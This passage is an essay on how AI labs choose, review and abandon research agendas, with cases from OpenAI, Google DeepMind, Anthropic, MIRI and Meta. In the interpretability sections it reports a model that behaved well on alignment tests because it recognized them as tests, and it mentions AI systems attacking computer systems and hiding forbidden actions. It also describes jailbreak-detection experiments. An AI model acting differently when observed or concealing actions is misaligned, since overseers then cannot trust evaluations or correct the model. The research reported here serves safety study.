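OpenAI appears to use its reviews mostly to enforce priorities. In Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), a December interview, chief research officer Mark Chen said that he and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki review all the company's research projects every one to two months. They list about 300 projects in a spreadsheet, try to understand each one as deeply as they can, and rank them. Chen wants the research staff of about 500 to know the core priorities, which he and Pachocki communicate in words and by how they allocate compute. Other work can exist, but it has to be "clearly number two".

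If the two leaders gave each project 20 minutes, a round would take them 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks. They probably spend much less time on most projects and rely on what the project leads tell them. Even the overloaded panels at the engineering consultancy never judged more than 118 proposals in a meeting. Chen and Pachocki see many of the same projects repeatedly, which must save time, but that doesn't help a new project built on unfamiliar ideas.

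Two labs could rank their projects identically and still differ in how much they concentrate their chips on a few of them. One might fund projects from the top of the list until its chips run out, while the other reserves a tenth of its chips for projects in the lower half. Chen said the hardest decisions are those where he has to tell people that OpenAI can't fund their project right now, so at least some projects fall below a cutoff.

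Chen also said that OpenAI uses more compute on exploration, meaning the search for the next major way of building AI, than on training the models it releases. He gave the company's early work on reasoning models as an example, and said it was very unpopular when it began. So a central ranking can protect an idea that most people in the field doubt, provided the people doing the ranking believe in it. But a lab could use most of its compute on exploration without supporting any agenda its leaders doubt. This is also OpenAI's own account, and some former staff dispute how it has allocated compute.

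### How Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed its mind

The best-documented case of a safety group reconsidering its priorities involves sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that represents a model's internal activity using a few features at a time from a very large set. Researchers hope that each feature matches a concept people can understand. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, and measured progress by how accurately they could reconstruct the model's activity from only a few features at a time.

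The scores improved, but nobody knew what score would make the technique useful. The team's leader, Neel Nanda (2025), wrote in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that he didn't think he had learned much in the first half of that year. He learned more once the team asked what it could do with the technique.

The team chose a task with a measurable answer, detecting prompts from users who want help with something harmful. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the results in March 2025. They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts, then tested them on 3,850 from different sources, some containing unfamiliar jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a model's safeguards). They compared autoencoder-based detectors with linear probes, simple classifiers that read the model's activity directly. They had expected a detector that relied on a few meaningful features to work better on unfamiliar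 prompts.

The linear probes were nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. A detector that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit its training examples. One that used about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probes on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The autoencoders' one success was helping the team notice accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, which the team then removed. Removing them made the comparison slightly unfair to the autoencoders, because the linear probes might otherwise have learned to rely on those differences.

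Smith and colleagues found the results disheartening, but not enough on their own to justify a change of direction. They also cited failures in other projects that had tried to use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to remove knowledge from models or steer their behavior. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods could match several of the technique's apparent successes. Nanda and Rajamanoharan also co-wrote that paper, so it isn't fully independent evidence. But according to *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers "really wanted SAEs to win", and their promising results kept disappearing when they tried hard to find a strong alternative to compare them with.

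Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, agreed that the experiment was valuable but disputed what it had tested. He argued that even an autoencoder that broke a model's activity into perfectly understandable parts might not produce better detectors. He also thought that if a simple classifier does a job well without anyone understanding the model, this counts against interpretability in general more than against autoencoders in particular. Nanda replied that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, so a large performance gap still looks bad for autoencoders. He added that his own team disagreed about how much weight the experiment deserved.

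This disagreement matters for stopping rules because a failed test doesn't show how much work a lab should stop. The same result could justify dropping sparse autoencoders, doing less interpretability research of any kind, or choosing a better test.

The team made the decision itself and attributes the change to results rather than to a scheduled date. Shah co-signed the March post. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published that December, thanks him for being right about many of its points long before the interpretability researchers were. So the freedom to choose projects apparently let them keep working in a way their lead already questioned. They eventually found the evidence for his view themselves. They now think they would have progressed much faster in 2024 if they had tested autoencoders on concrete tasks.

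The December post announced a larger change. The team had mainly aimed at complete reverse engineering, a full account of how a model computes its answers. It now looks for problems that matter for safety and measures progress on "proxy tasks", which stand in for the real goal and which researchers can study on current models.

Its leading example is work at Anthropic on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehavior on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had fallen to zero, largely because it had gotten much better at recognizing tests. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a pattern in the model's activity associated with being tested. When they subtracted the pattern, the model misbehaved about 8 percent of the time. Sparse autoencoders had not produced anything better for this purpose, despite years of work on them across the field.

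### What happened to the agenda it cut

The team kept sparse autoencoders as a tool, mainly for finding things in a model that nobody thought to look for. It also said it could return to researching them if, for example, there were significant progress on their core problems or a particularly important and tractable project came up. In December 2025 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a large collection of autoencoders and related tools for its open models, so the earlier work remained useful to outsiders.

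Later evidence mostly supports the decision to cut back. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on an artificial problem whose true features they knew in advance. The autoencoders recovered only 9 percent of those features.

It is less clear that the team was right to drop complete reverse engineering as its main goal. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues that researchers misread the evidence as showing that models tangle unrelated concepts together. If he is right, they can study a model's own neurons without first training an autoencoder to untangle them. He reports that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. A companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, presents neurons as predictable units that a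 short description can capture.

Both works come from Goodfire, a startup whose business is interpretability, so its researchers benefit from good news about the field. But the works give a reason to decide separately whether to abandon a method and whether to abandon its goal. A lab can be right to abandon only the method, and it can easily drop both when that method has dominated work on the goal for years.

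### Anthropic follows a similar path

Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change a year later. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the team's main focus as having been a long-term effort to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the previous year, the team had shifted toward research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also studies how models think at other levels of detail, so it has not limited itself to immediate applications.

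The reasons Lindsey gives first have more to do with demand for the team's help than with failures of its old agenda. Newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who monitor them by reading that reasoning may miss more. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take, and Anthropic needs people who can investigate what a model was "thinking" when it did so. The team announced the shift in an update on December 3, but it had taken place gradually, so that date isn't when anyone decided on it.

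An agenda can therefore lose resources without failing any test. Urgent work arrives, the people working on the long-term agenda are best able to do it, and each request for their help is reasonable. If every researcher on the agenda permanently shifts another 10 percent of their time to current problems each quarter, the agenda loses 40 percent of its staff time within a year, although nobody proposed a cut that large. A scheduled review could at least make the team notice the total.

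The two labs' decisions also aren't independent, since the Sonnet 4.5 work that Google DeepMind used to explain its new approach came from Lindsey's team. Each decision may be sensible given that lab's own opportunities, but when two of the largest industrial teams leave the same agenda within about a year, neither can assume that somebody else is covering it.

### MIRI and the judgment of its founders

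The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000. It changed direction several times without being guided by anything like the autoencoder experiment. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares, then its executive director, announced new research directions that needed more engineers than its older mathematical work did, and said that MIRI would keep most results private by default. MIRI continued the older work, called agent foundations, which tries to answer basic theoretical questions about reasoning and goals.

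Two years later, Malo Bourgon's *2020 Updates and Strategy* reported that the new push had largely failed, meaning that neither Yudkowsky nor Soares had enough hope for it to remain MIRI's main effort. The admission was unusually candid for a research organization that depended on donations. But the evidence was mostly the two leaders' own assessment of progress, which outsiders couldn't check because MIRI had kept the research private.

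The next big change came in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, which put policy and public communication ahead of research. Bourgon, by then chief executive, wrote that MIRI's leaders thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent a catastrophe. They had also seen that the public and policymakers were more willing to take the danger seriously after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Later in 2024, the agent foundations researchers left, and some continued their work independently.

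MIRI published these updates in November, December and January, when charities commonly report to their donors, and that may have influenced the timing. The changes themselves seem to have resulted from its leaders' loss of hope.

Founders do not always cling to their own agendas. After about three years, MIRI's Yudkowsky and Soares gave up on a program they had championed. The organization had no way to keep an agenda going after they lost confidence in it. Agent foundations lasted until 2024 as a minority agenda, but it lost its place once the leaders concluded that no alignment research was likely to work in time. If they were right about how much time was left, ending it was a good use of a small budget. MIRI has published no test that could have shown they were wrong.

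### Why people persist and what helps them stop

Most organizations continue projects even after the evidence suggests they are failing. In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997) ran experiments in which managers decided whether to keep a new product on the market after receiving evidence that it was failing. Managers tended to stay committed to the losing product, and giving them better information did little to change this. It helped to commit managers in advance to a stopping rule, which is a condition for ending a project that is written down before the project starts. It also helped to give the decision to a new person who had not launched the product.

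A follow-up, *Stuck in the Past* (Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin, 2006), suggests that better information wasn't enough because managers' early optimism affected how they interpreted later bad news. A researcher who expects an agenda to work can likewise blame each failure on the experiment rather than the agenda. The study used simulated business decisions with sales figures, though, and a product that misses its sales target has failed more clearly than most research agendas do.

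The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), a US government agency, uses something close to both scheduled strategy reviews and rules for stopping. It funds energy technologies that are too risky for most private investors. Its program directors agree on technical milestones with each research team and review progress every quarter. *Know When to Fold 'Em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) uses the agency's internal records to study how it managed projects after selecting them. Program directors often changed budgets and schedules, and poor performance made a project more likely to lose time or money.

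Program directors usually serve for about three years, so a project may come under a new director before it ends. They also have wide personal discretion. In an earlier paper, *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, Goldstein and Kearney found that directors tended to choose proposals on which outside reviewers disagreed, and that the lower-scoring proposals they chose did not perform noticeably worse. ARPA-E can take risks when choosing projects partly because it can stop them later. The records show how the agency behaves, but not whether it would have produced better technology by leaving its projects alone.

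After reviewing its projects from 2005 to 2010, the drug company AstraZeneca adopted a framework that asks whether each project has the right target, tissue, safety, patients and commercial potential. In the review, *Lessons learned from the fate of AstraZeneca's drug pipeline*, Cook and colleagues (2014) also blamed the company's numerical goals for drug candidates, which encouraged teams to push weak ones forward. Morgan and colleagues (2018) report in *Impact of a five-dimensional framework on R&D productivity at AstraZeneca* that the success rate from choosing a candidate to completing the last main stage of clinical trials rose from 4 percent in 2005–2010 to 19 percent in 2012–2016.

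The framework can't be credited with all of this improvement. The company also got a new chief executive in 2012, reorganized its research sites and concentrated on fewer diseases, some of which may have been easier to treat. There was no similar company without the framework for comparison, and AstraZeneca's own employees wrote the study. The company's starting rate was poor for the industry, so some improvement was likely anyway. A drug usually takes longer than five years to go from candidate to the end of trials, so the later figure has to combine different drugs at different stages.

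Even with a real rise in the success rate, the number of successes can fall. Suppose a company has 100 candidate drugs, of which four would succeed. It adopts stricter rules that remove 80 of them, including one of the four. Three of the remaining 20 succeed, so the success rate rises from 4 to 15 percent while the number of new medicines falls from four to three. This might still be an excellent trade if the 80 cancelled projects would have cost billions. But in a field where one success could matter more than everything else, a lost success deserves more attention than a higher success rate.

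### How good stopping rules can remove minority agendas

Repeated reviews can eventually cancel more good projects than bad ones, even if the leader's judgment stays equally accurate. Suppose a lab has 20 sound minority projects and 20 hopeless ones. At each review, its leader cancels each hopeless project with probability 0.5 and each sound one with probability 0.1, independently of earlier reviews. The first three reviews mostly remove hopeless projects, leaving about 15 sound projects and 2.5 hopeless ones on average. The next three cancel about four sound projects but only about two hopeless ones.

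At OpenAI's pace, six reviews take between six months and a year. A lab could reduce the damage by reviewing projects often at first and less often once they have survived two or three rounds. But if the leader's mistakes come from a fixed opinion rather than chance, the first review will remove most of the projects the leader misjudges, and spacing out later reviews won't save them.

Stopping rules also don't specify where the freed resources go. A lab might divide its resources equally among five agendas, so its effective number of agendas is 5. If one agenda fails a fair test and the lab gives that agenda's 20 percent to the leader's favorite, the shares become 40, 20, 20 and 20 percent, and the effective number falls to about 3.6. If a second agenda fails a fair test and its share also goes to the favorite, the shares become 60, 20 and 20 percent, and the effective number falls to about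 2.3. Both decisions to stop were correct, but the effective number would still be 5 if the lab had used the freed resources to start a new agenda each time.

A lab that wants to keep several agendas alive needs a rule for where resources go when an agenda is stopped, as well as a rule for when to stop it. It could return them to a budget reserved for exploratory work. The drawback is that extra people would sometimes do the most good on the leader's favorite agenda, as can happen in Kitcher's model. But without a rule for reassigning resources, even fair reviews will tend to concentrate the lab on that favorite.

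### Outside reviewers

Boulding and colleagues' results support bringing in someone who did not start the project. Google DeepMind recommends a mild version, in which researchers check in with someone outside the project who can help keep them grounded. That person may notice that the researchers are absorbed in an unproductive line of work. But an outsider who shares the lab's view of the problem is a poor judge of a minority agenda, and may be quicker to end it than the people who know it well.

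An outside reviewer is also more useful before the decisive test than after it. Marks published his objections to the autoencoder experiment after the results were out. If supporters and skeptics of an agenda agree on a test beforehand, they can write down what each result would count against. For example, they might agree that if autoencoders perform worse than linear probes on harmful prompts, the lab will halve its work on improving autoencoders but leave the rest of its interpretability research alone. Someone would still reinterpret the result, but the others could point to the signed agreement.

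A lab could have an outsider review its projects but leave the final decision to its leaders. If the leaders overrule a recommendation to continue a project, they would have to explain why in writing and wait one more cycle before ending it. Funding a small project for another cycle costs little, and the delay gives the researchers time to find another funder.

### Criteria fixed in advance

Anthropic has shown that a lab can set itself a dated research goal and report publicly on the result. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method that would find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty program combined. The program pays outsiders who find ways around the company's safeguards. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the goal's original wording, its target date of January 1, 2027, and the kind of report that would show whether it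 had been met. The company declared the goal complete on October 6, after comparing its automated system with bounties it ran between April and September.

Anthropic judged its own success. The condition was for finishing rather than giving up, but a stopping rule could take the same form. Because the old wording stays public, readers can see whether the company changes a goal after learning that it will miss it.

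The choice of criterion matters more than its date. A stopping rule for sparse autoencoders written at the start of 2024 might well have used reconstruction accuracy, which researchers were already trying to improve. The work would have passed, because reconstruction accuracy kept improving. Detecting harmful prompts was a better criterion because the technique could fail at it, and because people with no interest in autoencoders would care about the result.

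Google DeepMind's interpretability team now sets a time limit before it starts exploring an idea. It aims for two weeks, though it expects other groups to need different periods. By the end, the researchers should have found a proxy task that shows their insight is real. If they haven't, they can extend the limit once, by another fixed period, but the team advises against a second extension. It also describes the limit as a check-in, after which people may continue if they see signs of progress and consciously decide to.

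The same post gives an example of what such a limit might have prevented. A project that Lindsey supervised began with the vague question of what the "Assistant" character in a language model is. The researchers tried things for a month or two without a clear goal, then found a pattern in the model's activity that seemed to correspond to the character. Only then could they test something concrete, such as whether strengthening the pattern makes a model harder to jailbreak. The post concedes that the project might have gone nowhere if they had started from a proxy task.

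Google DeepMind's explanation is that Lindsey's team needs guardrails less because it has unusually good research taste and early access to new models. That may be true, but if a lab relaxes its stopping rule for people with good taste, somebody has to decide who has it, which raises the same problem as hiring for good judgment. It would be safer to let every researcher take a small number of long extensions without permission, perhaps one a year.

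Some critics object to task-based criteria altogether. One commenter on the December post argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and that asking researchers for a theory of change steers them away from important science. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects more narrowly that under such rules, the work that survives is whatever cleared the bar, "not whatever produced understanding". Google DeepMind's team grants that the most important insights might come from undirected exploration, and says its own members disagree about how much of it to do. But the team argues that the field probably has too much of it, because researchers already find this kind of work the most appealing.

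Criteria of this kind also favor agendas that researchers can test on current models. MIRI's theoretical work could hardly have passed a two-week check on a proxy task, whatever its long-term value. A lab can still set conditions for theoretical work, such as a proof of a named result or an independent expert's judgment that the central question has become clearer, and allow a year or more to meet them. The main agenda should have a written stopping rule too, because if only the minority agendas have to pass tests, the main one will outlast them even if it is no better.

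A lab can also write down what would make it restart an agenda, as the interpretability team did for sparse autoencoders. The conditions matter only if someone checks whether they have been met. One researcher could spend a few days a year comparing outside results with the conditions and report at a scheduled review. In 2026 that researcher would have had to mention Goodfire's work on neurons, which doesn't improve sparse autoencoders but bears on the goal they were meant to serve.

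## What happened when lab leaders concentrated on one bet

A lab can more easily spare resources for minority agendas when it is well ahead of its rivals. OpenAI and Meta both faced heavy competition in 2025 and concentrated on large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Most of the resulting disputes were about how to make AI more capable, so they are only indirect evidence about safety research, but safety researchers depend on many of the same executives for chips and staff.

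### OpenAI's shift toward ChatGPT

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported, after speaking to ten current and former employees, that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to ChatGPT's language models. The report also appeared in The Irish Times as *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*. OpenAI researchers apply to top executives for compute credits, and several people said that executives had recently often refused those who didn't work on language models, or granted them too little to validate their ideas. A grant that is too small can be worse than a refusal if leaders then count the failed test against the idea. The teams behind the video and image generators Sora and DALL-E felt neglected. A former senior employee said that other research was allowed in theory, but that people doing it felt like "a second-class citizen to the main bets".

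OpenAI had commercial reasons to concentrate. Google's Gemini 3 had outperformed its models on independent benchmarks, and in December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. One former employee told the newspaper that companies competing to have the best model every quarter often have to stick to what they know best.

Jerry Tworek, a vice president of research, was the most senior researcher to leave over the shift. He had run the team behind OpenAI's reasoning models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years*. Tworek wanted to work on continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data without losing what it learned earlier. In The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes*, he argues that a model has no good way to update its knowledge after failing at a problem.

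People close to Tworek told the Financial Times that OpenAI's leaders rejected his requests for more compute and staff, and that this led to a stand-off with Pachocki, the chief scientist. Pachocki reportedly disagreed with Tworek's specific approach and thought the company's existing language model architecture was more promising. Tworek left in January 2026.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have given up on continual learning itself. In a June 2026 interview, *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (Chen, 2026), the company's chief research officer said there were "many shots on goal" and that he was fairly sure it would work. So the dispute was probably about a method, much like the argument over sparse autoencoders. A lab can pursue a goal in several ways and still refuse to test the one a senior researcher believes in.

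Pachocki may also have been right. Tworek was once certain that scaling up reinforcement learning would lead directly to AGI, but he has since changed his mind, as he explains in The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*. He helped produce one of the field's biggest successes and then expected too much from it, but that doesn't settle whether his next idea deserved the compute. Outsiders don't know how much he asked for or what experiment he proposed.

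Tworek's own explanation for leaving focuses less on any one person. He says competition makes labs avoid risks, and organizational charts limit which research each team can do. He also says high pay makes researchers afraid of losing their jobs, so they choose projects likely to succeed soon. If he is right about pay, researchers might not use a protected budget even when leaders keep their promise not to touch it. They would also need to know that a failed exploratory project wouldn't damage their next performance review.

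### How both accounts could be true

Chen rejected the newspaper's description. He said that long-term, foundational research still accounted for most of OpenAI's compute and investment and included hundreds of bottom-up projects. This is compatible with what the employees said, because much foundational research is about language models, and the employees were complaining about what happened to research on other subjects.

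Suppose a lab divides its compute like this:

| Use of compute | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term research on language models | 45% | 55% |
| Long-term research on anything else | 10% | 5% |
| Training and improving current products | 45% | 40% |
| All long-term research | 55% | 60% |

In the second year, an executive can truthfully say that most compute goes to long-term research and that its share has risen, even though the lab has halved the share available for work on anything other than language models.

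The number of projects doesn't settle the question either. Suppose this lab has 100,000 chips and divides the 5 percent evenly among 200 small projects, so each gets 25 chips. If a convincing test takes 500 chips, none of the projects can run one, although the same 5,000 chips could run ten tests at a time. Even if each small project counts as a separate agenda and all the other work as one, the effective number of agendas is only about 1.1.

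OpenAI has not published the figures that would show how closely it resembles this example. The most useful would be the share of compute that went to work outside language models before and after the shift, and the number of projects that received enough compute to run their proposed tests. The Financial Times relied on anonymous sources, some of whom had left the company, and Chen was defending an employer that needs to recruit researchers and reassure investors.

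In the June interview, Chen confirmed part of this account, saying that OpenAI was focusing its bets and giving more direction about how to allocate compute. He described three research organizations: pre-training, which gives a model broad knowledge; reinforcement learning; and alignment together with post-training. Each has about three to five bets tied to the main roadmap, which would make nine to fifteen main bets in total. All three work on stages in building a language model, so someone who wants to build a different kind of model doesn't obviously fit into any of them.

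Managers also get flexible pools of compute for projects they believe in, so people other than Chen and Pachocki can approve work. This protects unpopular projects, but how well depends on how much the managers' judgment differs from theirs. Chen said that research managers are often those who did the best research in the past, and that they judge new researchers partly by whether the researchers' intuitions match their own. Adding more managers of this kind would rescue fewer unpopular projects than you would expect from their number, as with the reviewers who share their leader's judgment.

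Chen's best argument for concentrating is that he expects models to do more and more of the research themselves, which he thinks leaves only a small window for large new bets. If he is right, a project that needs five years may be worth very little. But this argument counts against almost every slow alternative to the main agenda, so a lab should attach a date to the forecast and check it. The argument is also much weaker for safety research that has to be ready before AI systems take over most of the work.

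### Meta's separate research laboratory

Meta had protected exploratory research differently, by giving it its own laboratory. In 2013 the company, then called Facebook, hired the AI pioneer Yann LeCun as founding director of its Fundamental AI Research laboratory (FAIR). LeCun considers language models useful but believes they will not lead to human-level intelligence. At Meta he developed V-JEPA, an architecture for "world models", which learn from video and spatial data how the physical world behaves.

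FAIR's position weakened in 2025, after Meta's language model Llama 4 disappointed. In June Meta made a deal worth about $14 billion with the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's AI work. LeCun, who had reported to Chris Cox, the chief product officer, now reported to Wang, according to Fortune (2025). In October Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division, including those of some senior FAIR directors, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. LeCun confirmed in November that he was leaving.

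LeCun gave his side in a Financial Times interview, which The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* summarizes. He said FAIR had many new ideas that Meta's product teams should have used, but the teams chose safe and proven ones. He described the company's new recruits as "completely LLM-pilled" and said many people at Meta would have liked him to stop calling language models a dead end in public. He said staying eventually became "politically difficult".

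Meta said it made the October cuts to move faster. Wang told employees in a memo that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to reach a decision. Meta doesn't seem to have rejected LeCun's research altogether. LeCun said Zuckerberg "really likes" the new architecture but that Meta would not invest in his startup, according to Briefly's *Meta Chief AI Scientist Yann LeCun says the Big Tech giant won't*. Meta does plan to work with the startup as a partner (Quantum Zeitgeist's *LeCun to Leave Meta, Start AI Research Company*). A leader can like an idea and still put everything else first, which affects the people working on it much as rejection would.

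LeCun's account deserves some caution because he now has a rival approach to promote. He also says he had no technical influence on Llama, so he isn't a direct witness to what went wrong with it. In Unsupervised Learning's *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (2026), he does make a checkable prediction that the industry will recognize a shift away from the current approach by early 2027.

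FAIR kept an unpopular agenda going for years, which the Superalignment compute pledge failed to do. But LeCun described FAIR as isolated within Meta, so that the rest of the company didn't pursue its ideas effectively, according to Video Highlight's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs*. FAIR's protection also seems to have depended on LeCun's standing and on who his boss was. Meta announced no fixed share of compute or staff for FAIR that would have survived a change in the reporting line.

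### OpenAI's safety teams in 2026

OpenAI's reorganizations in 2026 also affected its safety teams. Early in the year it disbanded its mission alignment team, which promoted the company's goal of making AGI benefit everyone, and moved its seven members to other teams (Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*). TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reports that in July the company put Mia Glaese in charge of both safety and research, and that Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, left.

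The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from the company's models. OpenAI denies this. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) explains that senior staff in different teams now cover different risks, which nobody disputes. This could put risk assessment closer to the engineers who can act on it, but there may be no single team that sees all the risks. In early August OpenAI slowed its next model after finding that the model's hacking abilities had reached a critical threshold, so someone at the company still had the authority to hold a model back.

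These changes show who assesses the risks of new models but give little indication of how much compute goes to longer-term alignment research. Altman's instruction to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on the core ChatGPT business may be the greater danger to that research, if managers apply it to work that won't improve the next product.

People can also leave an agenda without anyone closing their team. By August 2024, only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI were still there. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left, told Fortune (2024) that the departures weren't coordinated, just "people sort of individually giving up". Several more senior safety staff left in the summer of 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*.

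### The bets that paid off

OpenAI's leaders can cite their own record as evidence for concentrating on one bet. In 2024 the company released o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason through a problem before answering. The approach is now central to the leading models. Chen said the work was hard to start because the existing recipe of pre-training followed by post-training looked so promising. Even people at OpenAI asked, "Why do something when you have a machine that works?" He credited Pachocki, Sutskever and others with the conviction to pursue it, and said it then took a lot of steering to get the whole company behind the bet.

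The idea began as a minority project, so this was not simply a case of leaders overruling their researchers. Tworek recalled that a handful of "dreamers" believed in adding reinforcement learning to language models while everybody else was betting on larger pre-training runs, according to Stellar Moments' *Jerry Tworek* (2026), an unsigned summary of a podcast interview. Early experiments worked, and the company then committed itself, though a majority vote might have kept the project small. The experiments needed some compute for an idea that most colleagues doubted, and the commitment needed leaders with enough authority to move people who were still unconvinced.

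Reasoning models had support from two of the most powerful people at OpenAI. The models' success shows that leaders can be right when most of their staff are wrong, but not that OpenAI would have funded an equally good idea that its leaders doubted. Pachocki backed reasoning models, which Tworek helped build. When Tworek later wanted support for a different unpopular idea, Pachocki disagreed and the project didn't get the resources.

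OpenAI's earlier bet on scale also grew in stages. Its first GPT model had 117 million parameters in 2018, GPT-2 had 1.5 billion in 2019, and GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. The last step, a more than hundredfold increase, was still a gamble, but OpenAI's leaders had seen two smaller versions work before they paid for it. This resembles the arrangement in which many people can approve a cheap pilot and a second review decides which pilots to expand.

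OpenAI's bet on scale displaced other research, some of which later proved important. The company had used reinforcement learning to train agents to play the video game Dota 2, then largely abandoned that work for language models. In the Stellar Moments summary, Tworek explains that game-playing agents were limited because they had no broad knowledge of the world. Pre-training later supplied that knowledge, which made reinforcement learning much more useful. So the success of one agenda can make another worth reviving. OpenAI might have taken longer to build o1 if everyone who understood reinforcement learning had left in the meantime.

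Stories about successful bets also mislead readers about how often a leader's conviction is right. Suppose the leaders of 20 labs each concentrate on a different unpopular idea, and each idea has a 10 percent chance of succeeding. There is an 88 percent chance that at least one lab succeeds, and on average two will. The leaders whose bets succeed will look like visionaries even if all 20 had equally good judgment.

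A fairer test would count every bet leaders backed, every project they refused, and what became of each. OpenAI may already have some of the records this requires, because Chen said failed bets still produce valuable write-ups. He also said that several parts of the roadmap started with a researcher whose evidence changed the leaders' minds, but he didn't say how many researchers tried to change their minds and failed.

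### Leaving instead of staying in the minority

Researchers whose leaders won't support their ideas can pursue them elsewhere. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, launched with about $1 billion to develop world models, according to eWeek's *Yann LeCun, Meta’s Former AI Chief, Launches $1B Startup*. By August 2026, Tworek was also working outside the big labs to find a successor to today's model architectures (机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026)). The field will benefit if these agendas succeed, even though OpenAI and Meta didn't fully support them.

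This route is open mostly to famous people with ideas that could make money. Before its launch, AMI sought €500 million, which Fortune (2025) said could be one of the largest raises in AI history for a company at that stage. A junior researcher with an unusual alignment agenda can't expect to raise anything similar. Using 500 chips for 90 days at $2 an hour each would cost about $2.2 million, a small expense for AMI but a very large one for most safety nonprofits.

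Departures also reduce disagreement within the lab. Suppose five of a lab's 20 researchers favor agenda B, and the lab picks panels of four at random to review proposals. A panel then has a 72 percent chance of including at least one supporter of B. If four of the five leave and the lab replaces them with supporters of its main agenda, the chance falls to 20 percent. A proposal on B is then much less likely to find a champion, even though the approval rule hasn't changed.

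An organization can also plan a separation. Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021 to do theoretical alignment research, and it later built a team under Beth Barnes that tested AI models for dangerous capabilities. In 2023 the testing team became an independent organization, now called METR, while ARC continued its theoretical work. The two kinds of research needed different skills, so neither lost much by separating. ARC had supported the testing work, so the split served to let both agendas grow, not to rescue one that ARC's leaders doubted.

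METR still needs access to other organizations' models. AI companies have some reason to provide it, because an outside evaluation can reassure customers and governments. They have much less reason to help a team whose agenda they have just rejected, especially if its results might show that their main approach is unsafe.

How much a research agenda loses by leaving a lab depends on the resources it requires. Theorists need little beyond salaries and colleagues. LeCun needs many chips, but he can train his own models from scratch, so he doesn't need Llama. Researchers who study how training affects the behavior of the most capable models are the worst placed, because they may need unfinished versions of a model, its training data and permission to rerun part of the training. Models that anyone can download are a partial substitute, but they are usually less capable than the best private ones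 and often come without their training data.

Another lab may take such researchers in. Andrea Vallone, who led model policy research at OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in January 2026. She had worked on protecting the mental health of users who became attached to ChatGPT, which two people told the Financial Times was an "impossible" mission at OpenAI. A move like this can preserve an agenda as long as another lab with suitable models wants it. Tworek complains that the big labs are all doing much the same thing. If so, researchers may meet the same objections at each one.

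A lab that decides to drop an agenda of this kind could negotiate access with the team before it leaves. The lab could promise, for example, two years' use of certain models, a fixed amount of chip time and the right to publish results that reflect badly on the lab. The team has more bargaining power before it leaves than a year later, because the lab still wants a friendly departure.
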